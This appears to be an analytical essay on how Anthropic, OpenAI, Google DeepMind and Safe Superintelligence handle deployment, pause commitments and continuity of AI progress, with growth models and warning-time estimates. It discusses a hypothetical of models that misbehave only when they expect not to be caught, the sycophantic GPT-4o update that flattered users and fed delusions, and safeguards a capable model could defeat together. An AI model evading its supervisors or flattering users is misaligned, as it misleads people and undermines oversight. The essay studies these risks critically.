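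Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Suppose five companies have similar models and the most careful one stops. Criminals and customers can still use the other four. The company that stopped loses revenue it could have spent on safety research, and regulators and competitors may listen to it less. The average developer at the frontier is now less careful, so the pause may not reduce the total risk at all, despite what the company gave up.

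I find this convincing for a company in a close race whose main worry is misuse. It is less convincing for the leader, because if no rival can yet build the dangerous model, the leader's pause delays the danger. Anthropic made some allowance for this, as TIME reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. But a company is seldom sure that it leads, and rivals are often only months behind, so the promise doesn't apply in the close races where developers are most tempted to skimp on safety.

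Anthropic's argument also leaves out the effect a pause could have as a warning. Anthropic had planned to warn the world if AI proved uncontrollable, and few warnings would be more credible than a leading company refusing to continue with a model worth billions of dollars. Governments might ignore the warning, and competitors might simply take the customers. But a full estimate of how a pause would affect total risk must include the chance that others respond, and Anthropic assumes that they carry on. It supported this assumption only by describing how a pause could backfire, without showing how likely that was.

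Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft of the new policy, told TIME that the change was understandable but a bad sign for the world's ability to handle the risks. He liked the emphasis on openness but worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. The old policy had provided such a moment. Competition also hardly seems like new information, since Anthropic had warned about races in March 2023, before it promised to pause, and such a commitment matters most when competitors are moving fast.

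In place of the pause, Anthropic introduced regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic hopes the list will force its departments to work together and encourage other developers to publish their own. It says the goals may change, but that it will try not to weaken one merely because it cannot meet it.

Under the Roadmap, unlike a threshold, a delay in safety work leads to a new date and an explanation, and model development can continue in the meantime. In the first changes, on May 5, 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of its most ambitious security research from May 15 to September 30, because it wanted the people involved to work on more immediate improvements. It gave up setting a new goal for data retention, saying that other internal processes would keep the work moving. It had also become skeptical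 that isolated networks, which would keep AI development apart from outside systems, were feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". These decisions may all be sensible, and Anthropic explained them openly.

Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-level research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its deadline for a broad improvement in the security of its own systems is July 1, 2027. If both dates prove right, Anthropic will have systems that can do this work several months before the security improvement is in place. The old policy was written for this kind of mismatch and would have given Anthropic a reason to wait.

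### Whether the frameworks supply a trigger

OpenAI's framework sets a fairly good trigger for acting on one of the harms the company worried about in its 2023 post, helping malicious people. It specifies which abilities count, who reviews the tests and what the company must do afterward. If a model can automate attacks on well-defended targets, OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing it, and critics can cite the sentence that requires this.

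The framework mostly leaves out economic and social disruption, which also worried OpenAI in 2023, because OpenAI tracks only harms that are immediate or irreversible and this disruption usually builds up slowly. The first version included a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in 2025, arguing that society has to deal with much of that problem. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that a role for society does not excuse OpenAI from doing its own part. The removal shows that a company can drop a trigger before a model reaches it.

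In 2023, OpenAI presented an unsafe race as a reason to reconsider its plans. Under its 2025 framework, it may instead relax its own safeguards if a rival races ahead without any. Anthropic first cited the danger of races, then cited competition as a reason to drop its pause. None of the three frameworks includes a commitment to slow down because the race has become too dangerous.

The rival clauses weaken the rules most when several companies reach a dangerous ability at about the same time, which is probably the normal case because leads at the frontier last only months. OpenAI's rules still apply in full as long as no competitor has a comparable model without safeguards. If OpenAI did use its clause, it would have to admit publicly that it was lowering its standards.

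The companies have revised their frameworks at different rates. Anthropic issued four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between February and July 2026. The last of these, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Google DeepMind published a third version of its framework in September 2025, which added a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's April 2025 framework was still in force in the summer of 2026, though the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach.

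A company that can change a rule whenever it becomes inconvenient has made a weaker promise than the word "commitment" suggests, though frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast and a rule written in 2023 could easily have guarded against the wrong thing. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and ideally a full argument, backed by evidence, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. This would be stricter than a threshold, which lets development continue until a test finds a danger. Development would instead stop until someone had made the case for safety, so a test's failure to find a danger would no longer be enough to proceed. OpenAI called the full version an aspiration and was still working on the framework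 that would put it into practice.

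## 2025: OpenAI's argument from continuous progress

OpenAI's April 2025 framework makes an exception to iterative deployment for dangers in which the first mistake could do too much harm. The company had defended iterative deployment in general a month earlier, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, where it said it had changed its mind about how AGI would arrive. It had once expected a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but it now expected the first AGI to be one of many systems, each somewhat more useful than the last.

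OpenAI thought each view called for a different approach to safety. If AGI comes suddenly, developers can learn little about it from weaker systems, so they can only practice by treating those systems more cautiously than their abilities seem to require. Developers can learn to make the next system safe from the current one if AGI comes gradually. OpenAI thought laboratory experiments were not enough for this because real use reveals threats that researchers miss. It concluded that if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

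This is a stronger claim than the one OpenAI made in 2023, when it promised to weigh the benefits of deployment against harms such as an unsafe race. If release is a safety measure, a company that holds back a model gives up some safety as well as revenue.

OpenAI mostly asserted that progress is continuous rather than arguing for it, though it observed that models had become steadily more useful over the years. Google DeepMind argued for a similar premise at length a month later. OpenAI's own example was "the new paradigm of chain-of-thought models", which write out their reasoning before they answer. This fits the premise poorly, because lessons from old models are least likely to apply when the paradigm is new. OpenAI also expected the world after AGI to differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s, and thought the change would begin within a few years. Even if progress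 is continuous, small steps can come too quickly for people to learn much from each one.

### Steady progress and sudden failure

OpenAI's conclusion doesn't follow even if progress is continuous, because a model's ability can grow smoothly while its behavior changes abruptly. Suppose each new model is slightly better than the last at evading its supervisors, and misbehaves only when it predicts that it won't be caught. Four successive models score 40, 45, 50 and 55 for this skill, and the supervisors catch any misbehavior by a model that scores below 52. The first three models behave well because they correctly predict that they would be caught. The fourth misbehaves and nobody notices. Its skill grew by the same five points as before, but the first three deployments had produced only reassuring evidence.

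Real models may misjudge their chances and make clumsy attempts early, as Anthropic hoped in 2023. Those attempts would give some warning, but it would come from the models' mistakes rather than from smooth progress.

OpenAI partly acknowledged the problem. It was cautious about assuming "alignment by default", and it accepted that lessons from earlier models or other training methods were not definitive for future ones. These concessions support only the weaker conclusion that deployment is one useful source of evidence about the next system. OpenAI also expected that some future models might be too risky for an ordinary release. It might then test a model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. It referred to its Preparedness Framework for help with such decisions.

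Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time, but he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). Steady technical progress doesn't guarantee small changes between releases, because each company decides how often to release. If a company trains five successively better models and releases only the fifth, the public sees one large jump even if the company's own progress was smooth.

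In early 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment but thought OpenAI's assumption of continuity was far too strong. His *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* listed several OpenAI releases that had already felt like jumps, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. He was more worried that safety methods would stop working just as AI became capable enough to make their failure dangerous. He thought the two would probably happen together, since greater capability is a main cause of both. He thought iterative deployment works well only if the company also uses it "to figure out when to stop". OpenAI's statement doesn't describe any evidence from deployment that would make the company hold back the next model.

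He also questioned OpenAI's plan to stack several safeguards so that all of them would have to fail before an accident. If four safeguards each fail one time in ten and fail independently, all four fail together one time in 10,000, but if a model can defeat all of them with the same skill, they fail together one time in ten. Mowshowitz thought very capable models would be closer to the second case, and the extra layers would be worth perhaps one more chance, not four. Experience with weaker models could easily hide this, because a confused model or an ordinary scammer may get past one safeguard and still be stopped by the next.

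OpenAI said little about how its releases affect competitors. It called the launch of ChatGPT a Rorschach test, in which people who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn and people who expected a jump saw a setback for safety. Mowshowitz replied that the launch mattered mainly because it set off a surge of use, interest and spending on AI, which had little to do with whether progress is continuous. This is a good objection, because someone can believe that AI improves in small steps and still think that ChatGPT sped up everyone's progress. He added that releasing every model as soon as it is ready makes other companies expect to do the same.

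### The argument over GPT-2

OpenAI used GPT-2 to illustrate its old view. It said it had treated the model with "outsized caution" because it was practicing for a sudden AGI. In an earlier wording, which Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI called this caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of such systems.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who took part in the discussions about GPT-2, praised most of the statement but rejected this history. Nolan quotes him as writing that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. Brundage asked what part of the decision had assumed that AGI would be discontinuous, and answered, "None of it".

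The evidence from 2019 mostly supports Brundage. The misuse OpenAI feared, such as fake news and spam, is possible whether AGI comes suddenly or gradually. His account simplifies a little, though, since OpenAI didn't adopt staged release until three months after it withheld the full model.

The lack of harm afterward doesn't settle whether the caution was excessive. Suppose a release has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and a company can remove the danger by waiting, at a cost of $10 million. The expected damage is $50 million, so waiting is worthwhile, but 19 times out of 20 it will look unnecessary in hindsight. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Brundage argued that many safety experts had appreciated OpenAI's caution given what people knew at the time. Mowshowitz similarly argued that a company using iterative deployment can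 still turn the model off while it tests the theory that nothing bad will happen. That was only partly true of GPT-2, since OpenAI could not recall the versions it had already published.

Brundage was more concerned about the future. He thought OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to delay a release would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". OpenAI did not state such a rule, and in the same document it wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize. But it discussed only one past act of restraint in any detail, and it now considered that restraint outsized. If staff learn from this example that caution tends to look foolish later, they will find it harder to argue for a delay when the evidence is still incomplete, which is when a delay would be most useful.

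Other critics told Nolan that OpenAI was experimenting on the public. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, warned that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful behavior before a company has fully dealt with it. This happened at OpenAI within two months.

### The update that flattered people

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, to give it a more intuitive personality. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

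OpenAI corrected the fault quickly:

- On Thursday, April 24, it began the rollout, which it completed on Friday.
- Over the next two days it monitored early use, including feedback from users. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong.
- Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm.
- On Monday, April 28, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

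The whole episode therefore lasted about five days. OpenAI published a short explanation on April 29 and a much fuller one on May 2.

The fault came from training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI had also made other changes, including some to how the model used its memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

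OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts, and later described this as "the wrong call".

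The user trial was a poor check for this fault because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also used as part of the model's training. A model that has learned to please people will do well on such a test. This is an ordinary example of Mowshowitz's worry about safeguards that fail together, and it involved no deliberate deception by the model.

OpenAI could also have caught the problem without a public release. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but it had not yet made this work part of its release process. Deployment did show the company how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which would have been harder to learn in a laboratory. OpenAI had seen much less of this use a year earlier.

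OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them perfectly and users liked the model. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so it promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations. OpenAI had already said in its earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose among several personalities.

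### Why this correction was fast

The withdrawal is good evidence for part of OpenAI's argument. Within about a week of finishing the rollout, the company noticed a fault that its tests had missed, found a probable cause, removed the fault and changed its procedures. But the conditions were favorable. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, which was close to the frequent, small-step release that Trager recommended. The previous version still worked, and OpenAI could restore it for everyone without asking anyone's permission.

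The fault was also easy to see because it appeared in ordinary conversations with a product that 500 million people used each week. Many of them recognized it and complained. A fault that affected one user in a million each week might have gone unnoticed, because most of the 500 people it reached would have had no reason to think it had happened to anyone else. Users would not complain about a model that misbehaved only when nobody could check its work.

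Even sycophancy is partly hidden, because people who enjoy being agreed with may not see a problem. People noticed the April update because it was so extreme. But OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update, so restoring the previous version may have removed only the worst of the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode grew out of a New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". Restoring an older model doesn't help people who have already acted on bad advice.

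Five days could be far too long if the harm is irreversible. If the update had given one user working instructions for a biological weapon, that user would still have had them after OpenAI withdrew the model on Tuesday. OpenAI accepted that its tests "won't catch everything" and thought real use was especially helpful for finding subtle problems such as changes in tone. It relied on extensive testing before launch for severe dangers it already knew about. This division is sensible, but it doesn't cover a severe danger that nobody has thought to test for.

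### A company that planned to release nothing

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had already chosen the opposite plan. He had co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI far more capable than people. He left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company calls itself a "straight-shot" laboratory with only one product, a safe superintelligence. According to GZERO Media, Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company would "not do anything else up until then", to avoid a "competitive rat race".

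The GPT-4o update gives this plan some support, since OpenAI launched the update partly because users liked it. A company without users would not have trained on their approval or felt pressure to satisfy them. But with nobody outside to report problems, it would have depended entirely on its own tests and its staff's judgment. At OpenAI, the tests missed the problem and managers overruled the staff who sensed it.

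Safe Superintelligence wants to make AI more capable as quickly as it can, provided that safety "always remains ahead". It doesn't say how it would measure whether safety was ahead, or what it would do if safety fell behind. It rejects OpenAI's approach to release but leaves open the same questions about warning and correction.

A company also can't easily escape commercial pressure by having nothing to sell. Hetzner (2024) pointed out that Sutskever's company had not explained how it would pay its bills or earn a return for its investors. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company was focusing on research and that the answer would "reveal itself". By then it had raised $3 billion. Meta had tried to buy it while it was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. Sutskever refused, but the company's chief executive, a co-founder, left for Meta.

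Sutskever argued that a company without products can still keep up in research, because rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers and much of their staff's time on product features. Patel replied that, by public estimates, companies like OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised in total. Sutskever thought his company had enough computing power to prove its ideas, since rivals divide theirs among many projects. If he is wrong, a company that takes less care than his plan calls for may build superintelligence first.

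### Sutskever on gradual release

In the same interview, Patel asked whether the company still planned to go straight to superintelligence. Sutskever answered, "Maybe." He still liked the idea of staying out of the market until the company was ready, but he might change the plan if superintelligence took a long time. He expected AI that learns as well as people do to take five to 20 years. He also saw great value in having the most powerful AI out in the world.

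Patel made the usual case for learning from use. Engineers had made airplanes and Linux safer mostly by deploying them and fixing the failures they noticed, and he did not see why superintelligence should be different. The analogy works for faults that people can survive and study. After an airplane crash, investigators can look for the cause and engineers can use the findings to make other airplanes safer.

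Sutskever answered that he would release even a superintelligence gradually. "Gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan", he said, and the only question was what to release first. He imagined a system like a brilliant 15-year-old that knows little but can learn any job, and that would keep learning after release. This narrows his disagreement with OpenAI, but a model that keeps learning is harder to test. Tests before release would measure only its initial behavior, so developers would have to keep testing it as it changed, and different copies might learn different things.

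Sutskever had also come to place more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", though he said only that this might affect his company's plans. OpenAI wanted to find and fix faults, while Sutskever thought people could not imagine very powerful AI until they saw it, and that an essay about what AI will do is much less convincing than an AI that does it. He predicted that once AI began to feel powerful, companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety, fierce competitors would work together on it, and governments and the public would want to act.

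Under this argument, a visible demonstration could persuade people to prepare before a danger arrives. This works only if the demonstration is alarming enough to make people act but not yet dangerous enough to cause a disaster. It also depends on competitors responding with caution, although ChatGPT, the most influential demonstration so far, made them hurry. Sutskever supported his prediction with only one example, a small first step toward cooperation between OpenAI and Anthropic, so the assumption about competitors has little support.

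By August 2026, Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company might be about to present its first product. In *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 wrote that the investor Gavin Baker had said the company planned to release its first model that month. Releasing any model short of superintelligence would depart from the company's 2024 plan.

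### Warning and shared standards

In November 2025, OpenAI took up the question of rivals in *AI progress and recommendations*. It wrote that AI had gone in a few years from software tasks that take a person seconds to tasks that take more than an hour, and that it expected AI would soon handle tasks that take days or weeks. It thought the most capable systems were "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%".

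In 2025 OpenAI thought its safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In 2023 it had written only that developers might need to slow down at critical junctures, so naming one was an improvement. But it still didn't say what evidence would justify a slowdown or who would call for it. It also wrote that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to align and control it robustly. That rule covers deployment but not training, and much of the danger from an AI that improves itself could arise before anyone outside the company has used it.

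OpenAI proposed that frontier developers agree on shared safety principles, tell one another about new risks and find ways to reduce the pressure to race. They might, for example, adopt common standards for testing whether people can control an AI that is trying to evade control. OpenAI compared this to building codes and fire standards, which have saved many lives. The comparison is apt, but governments wrote many of those codes after deadly fires and enforce them by law. OpenAI's proposed agreement would be voluntary, and developers might not get a chance to learn from a first disaster.

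OpenAI also asked developers and governments to keep measuring AI's effects, because they are hard to predict. It wanted a field of defenses similar to cybersecurity, with monitoring systems and emergency response teams. These would help society notice and respond to problems, which one company cannot do by withdrawing its own model.

In the same post, OpenAI was less sure than it had been in March that gradual progress would leave time to adapt. It described two views. One is that AI will spread like earlier technologies, so society can adjust and ordinary policy will work. The other is that superintelligence will develop and spread faster than anything people have seen before. OpenAI didn't choose between them. It wanted little new regulation for AI at about the current level of ability. It thought that if the second view was right, typical regulation could not do much, and developers would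 probably have to work closely with the executive branch and with agencies in several countries. OpenAI did not explain how anyone could tell which view was right in time to set up that cooperation.

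## April 2025: Google DeepMind's argument for approximate continuity

On April 2, 2025, a month after OpenAI's statement, Google DeepMind (2025) announced *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Shah and colleagues gave evidence for a premise of continuous progress similar to OpenAI's, but concluded instead that they could test their safety methods as AI improved and put off planning for the most distant dangers.

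Google DeepMind favors gradual release for most risks. Under a strategy it calls "observe and mitigate", a developer widens access in stages, watches for problems and adds safeguards against those it finds. Like OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind makes an exception for severe harms, which it defines as incidents that significantly harm humanity. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to rule out by calculation, before any test, that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere.

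Precaution is difficult too, because developers who prepare for dangers they have never seen may prepare for the wrong ones. As a compromise, Shah and colleagues work now on dangers that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and defer the rest until there is more evidence. The deferred dangers include AI that edits its own weights, AI whose goals drift as it learns while in use, and superintelligence. Deferring them is safe only if AI doesn't skip the intermediate stages, so the plan depends on approximate continuity.

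### Smooth relative to effort

Approximate continuity means that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort, however fast they grow over calendar time. Suppose capabilities rise one step each time research effort doubles, and effort doubles every year. If AI takes over the research and effort starts to double every month, capabilities will rise twelve times as fast over calendar time, but each doubling of effort will still add one step.

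Google DeepMind's paper defines continuity relative to inputs, so expecting both continuity and an explosion of progress is consistent. A footnote adds that a sufficiently drastic acceleration relative to the inputs would still count as a jump. Samuel Albanie, a core contributor to the paper, discussed approximate continuity and accelerating improvement as a single topic on the podcast AXRP (2025).

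*Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes a true step, which has no intermediate points, from a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. The slope's intermediate points help a developer only if it stops to examine them.

Shah and colleagues can tolerate sudden improvements that are:

- not too large, so that no model goes in one jump from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably;
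- not too frequent, so that developers can deal with the few surprises at reasonable expense;
- not too general, so that a sudden gain stays within a narrow ability.

The limit on size is fairly clear, but Google DeepMind gives no number for how often surprises may happen or how many abilities a single surprise may affect. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Mowshowitz called the assumption "scary as all hell" and complained that he could not tell what would break it or how heavily the company relied on it. A precise answer may be hard to give because, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, nobody has a scale of AI ability on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. The apparent size of a jump therefore depends partly on the test.

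The tolerance for narrow jumps is the least convincing of the three. Shah and colleagues reason that a model with one suddenly improved skill will still lack others that it needs for real tasks. That is true while the model lacks several skills, but if it lacks only one, a narrow improvement can greatly increase what an attacker can do with it. Suppose a cyberattack has five stages, and a model succeeds 95% of the time at four of them and 5% of the time at the fifth. It completes about 4% of its attacks. If the next model improves only at the fifth stage, to 95%, it completes about 77%.

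### The evidence for continuity

Shah and colleagues support the assumption with four claims. The first is that large jumps are rare in any field where many people are working hard on the same goal, because the work divides into many smaller problems. If researchers must solve all of them, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If one solution can substitute for another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, so a single surprise matters less. A historical survey by Grace and colleagues did find several technologies that leapt ahead by more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Because they had searched extensively for such cases, they concluded that a similar leap in AI was fairly unlikely.

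The second claim is that general ability has grown smoothly so far. In studies published in 2024, researchers used smaller models to predict how larger ones would perform:

- Owen predicted overall scores on two broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points.
- Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power needed to train it.
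- Ruan and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained most of the variation in eight benchmark scores, and that the main one grew smoothly while computing power increased 100,000-fold.

These results count against a sudden, general leap in capabilities, but an error of 20 points means that a company that forecast a score of 50% could end up with a model that scores 70%. The forecasts are also of averages, which can stay on trend even if one dangerous skill departs from it.

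The third claim is about individual skills, which are less predictable. Researchers had reported many cases of "emergence", in which larger models suddenly succeed at a task that smaller ones could not do. Shah and colleagues searched this literature for models jumping from chance to more than 90% accuracy and found only a few. Most reported jumps were no larger than 50 percentage points. GPT-3 made one of the large leaps on arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4 made another on Hindsight Neglect, a test other researchers had chosen because larger models tended to do worse on it. Each of these leaps came with a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training computation.

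Some of the leaps may come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has ten parts, and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each part right 80% of the time passes 11% of the time. At 90% per part it passes 35% of the time, and at 99% it passes 90% of the time. Steady improvement in the skill can therefore produce a sudden jump in the score. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most apparent cases of emergence in one large collection of tasks used all-or-nothing scoring, and that giving partial credit made the trends smoother.

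Shah and colleagues rightly doubt that this helps their case much. Real tasks often have equally strict standards, since a program with one serious error may not run at all. People may also think of the smoother measure only after the sudden improvement has surprised them.

Google DeepMind's fourth claim is that specific theories of a future jump in AI capabilities seem unlikely. It takes threshold effects most seriously, where a model might, for example, become coherent enough in its reasoning to gain many new abilities at once. It replies that other technologies also have thresholds but seldom jump. It cites chain-of-thought prompting, which helps only models above a certain size. Even so, this method overtakes direct answers gradually, and average performance with it rises smoothly.

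Google DeepMind also describes a danger that studies of emergence mostly do not measure, because many of them change only a model's size. Better instructions, software tools or further training can also make a model more capable, often with little computing power. If someone outside the company finds such a method and it works through an ordinary API, every user of a released model could gain an ability that nobody has tested for safety. This is a drawback of release, because the company cannot control when the improvement happens.

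Shah and colleagues judge the evidence "relatively robust" overall. That seems fair for the period the evidence covers, provided developers take small steps. Shah and colleagues would have to rethink their plan if an entirely different way of building AI replaced the current one. They also think a new training method within the current approach could bring a discontinuous improvement, though they consider this unlikely.

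### What happened after the studies

The rise of chain-of-thought models, also called reasoning models, was a partial test of approximate continuity. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability clearly accelerated around the time these models appeared in 2024. The measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so other abilities may not have accelerated as much. The episode is compatible with approximate continuity because progress accelerated rather than jumped, and companies were also increasing the computing power and effort behind their models. However, a forecast based on the old trend would have underestimated later progress.

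More recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The main result, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Shah and colleagues had called this acceleration plausible, and it began within about 18 months of their paper.

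It is much harder to tell whether Anthropic's progress was smooth relative to its inputs. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and thought it fitted a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. If Anthropic put far more computing power into Mythos, capabilities could have jumped over time but still grown smoothly relative to inputs. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Outsiders can see capabilities and dates, but testing approximate continuity also requires knowing the inputs, many of which companies keep secret.

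### When AI improves itself

Shah and colleagues use a simple growth model to explain why progress might run away. They take it from a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues, who had adapted it from economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the proportional growth rate of efficiency, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, the growth rate less than doubles because some of the extra effort is wasted. The exponent β measures how much harder new improvements become to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

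Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, c. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so I equals cA. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

The ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research, determines how efficiency grows. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially, with each doubling taking as long as the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time and growth becomes hyperbolic, meaning the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Real progress would run into some limit first, but it could be extremely fast until then.

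A small difference in r has a large effect. Suppose that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months. If r is 0.83, ten doublings take about nine years. If r is 1.2, they take less than three years, and the equation reaches infinity within four years.

Erdil and colleagues had the best data for computer chess, where they estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. This suggests that chess software alone would not have set off a runaway, but 1 is only slightly more than one standard error above the estimate, so the result does not rule one out. Chess programs are also very different from frontier models. In computer vision, reinforcement learning and two other fields, the central estimates were above 1, but the data were too poor to establish that the true values were also above 1.

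The model makes two simplifications with opposite effects. It leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, so it probably overstates how fast automated research could go. It also holds the stock of chips fixed, although companies keep buying more, and so understates that speed. Shah and colleagues conclude only that hyperbolic growth is plausible enough to prepare for. Some of the economists they cite expect AI to add little to growth for decades, while others think growth could explode this century.

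According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would keep progress from accelerating further. This observation makes a runaway somewhat more likely than the chess estimate alone suggests. But it doesn't measure r, because people still take part in the research and the company's computing power is growing.

### From doubling times to warning time

Approximate continuity implies that there will be intermediate systems, but not how long a developer will have to study them. That time can be roughly estimated using METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Kinniment and colleagues put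 the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, when the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours.

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

warning time = doubling time × log2(dangerous task length / current task length)

Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person 167 hours, or about a working month. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings. That would take about 18 months if each doubling takes seven months, 9.5 months at METR's latest rate, and 4.7 months if the doubling time halves again. A company that needs a year to build and test a safeguard would have had enough time at the seven-month rate, but wouldn't at METR's latest rate.

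The current horizon is also uncertain. The LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because people differ greatly in how long they take to do the same task. If METR's timings were off by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The table applies an error of that size to the 27-hour figure and gives the warning time in months.

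| Doubling time | Current horizon 12 hours | Current horizon 27 hours | Current horizon 62 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 27 | 18 | 10 |
| 3.6 months | 14 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 1.8 months | 7 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

Assuming a constant doubling time may be too optimistic. If each doubling took 20% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the warning time would shrink from 9.5 months to about eight. Some of that time may already have passed, because METR's figure is for public models and excludes stronger models in internal use.

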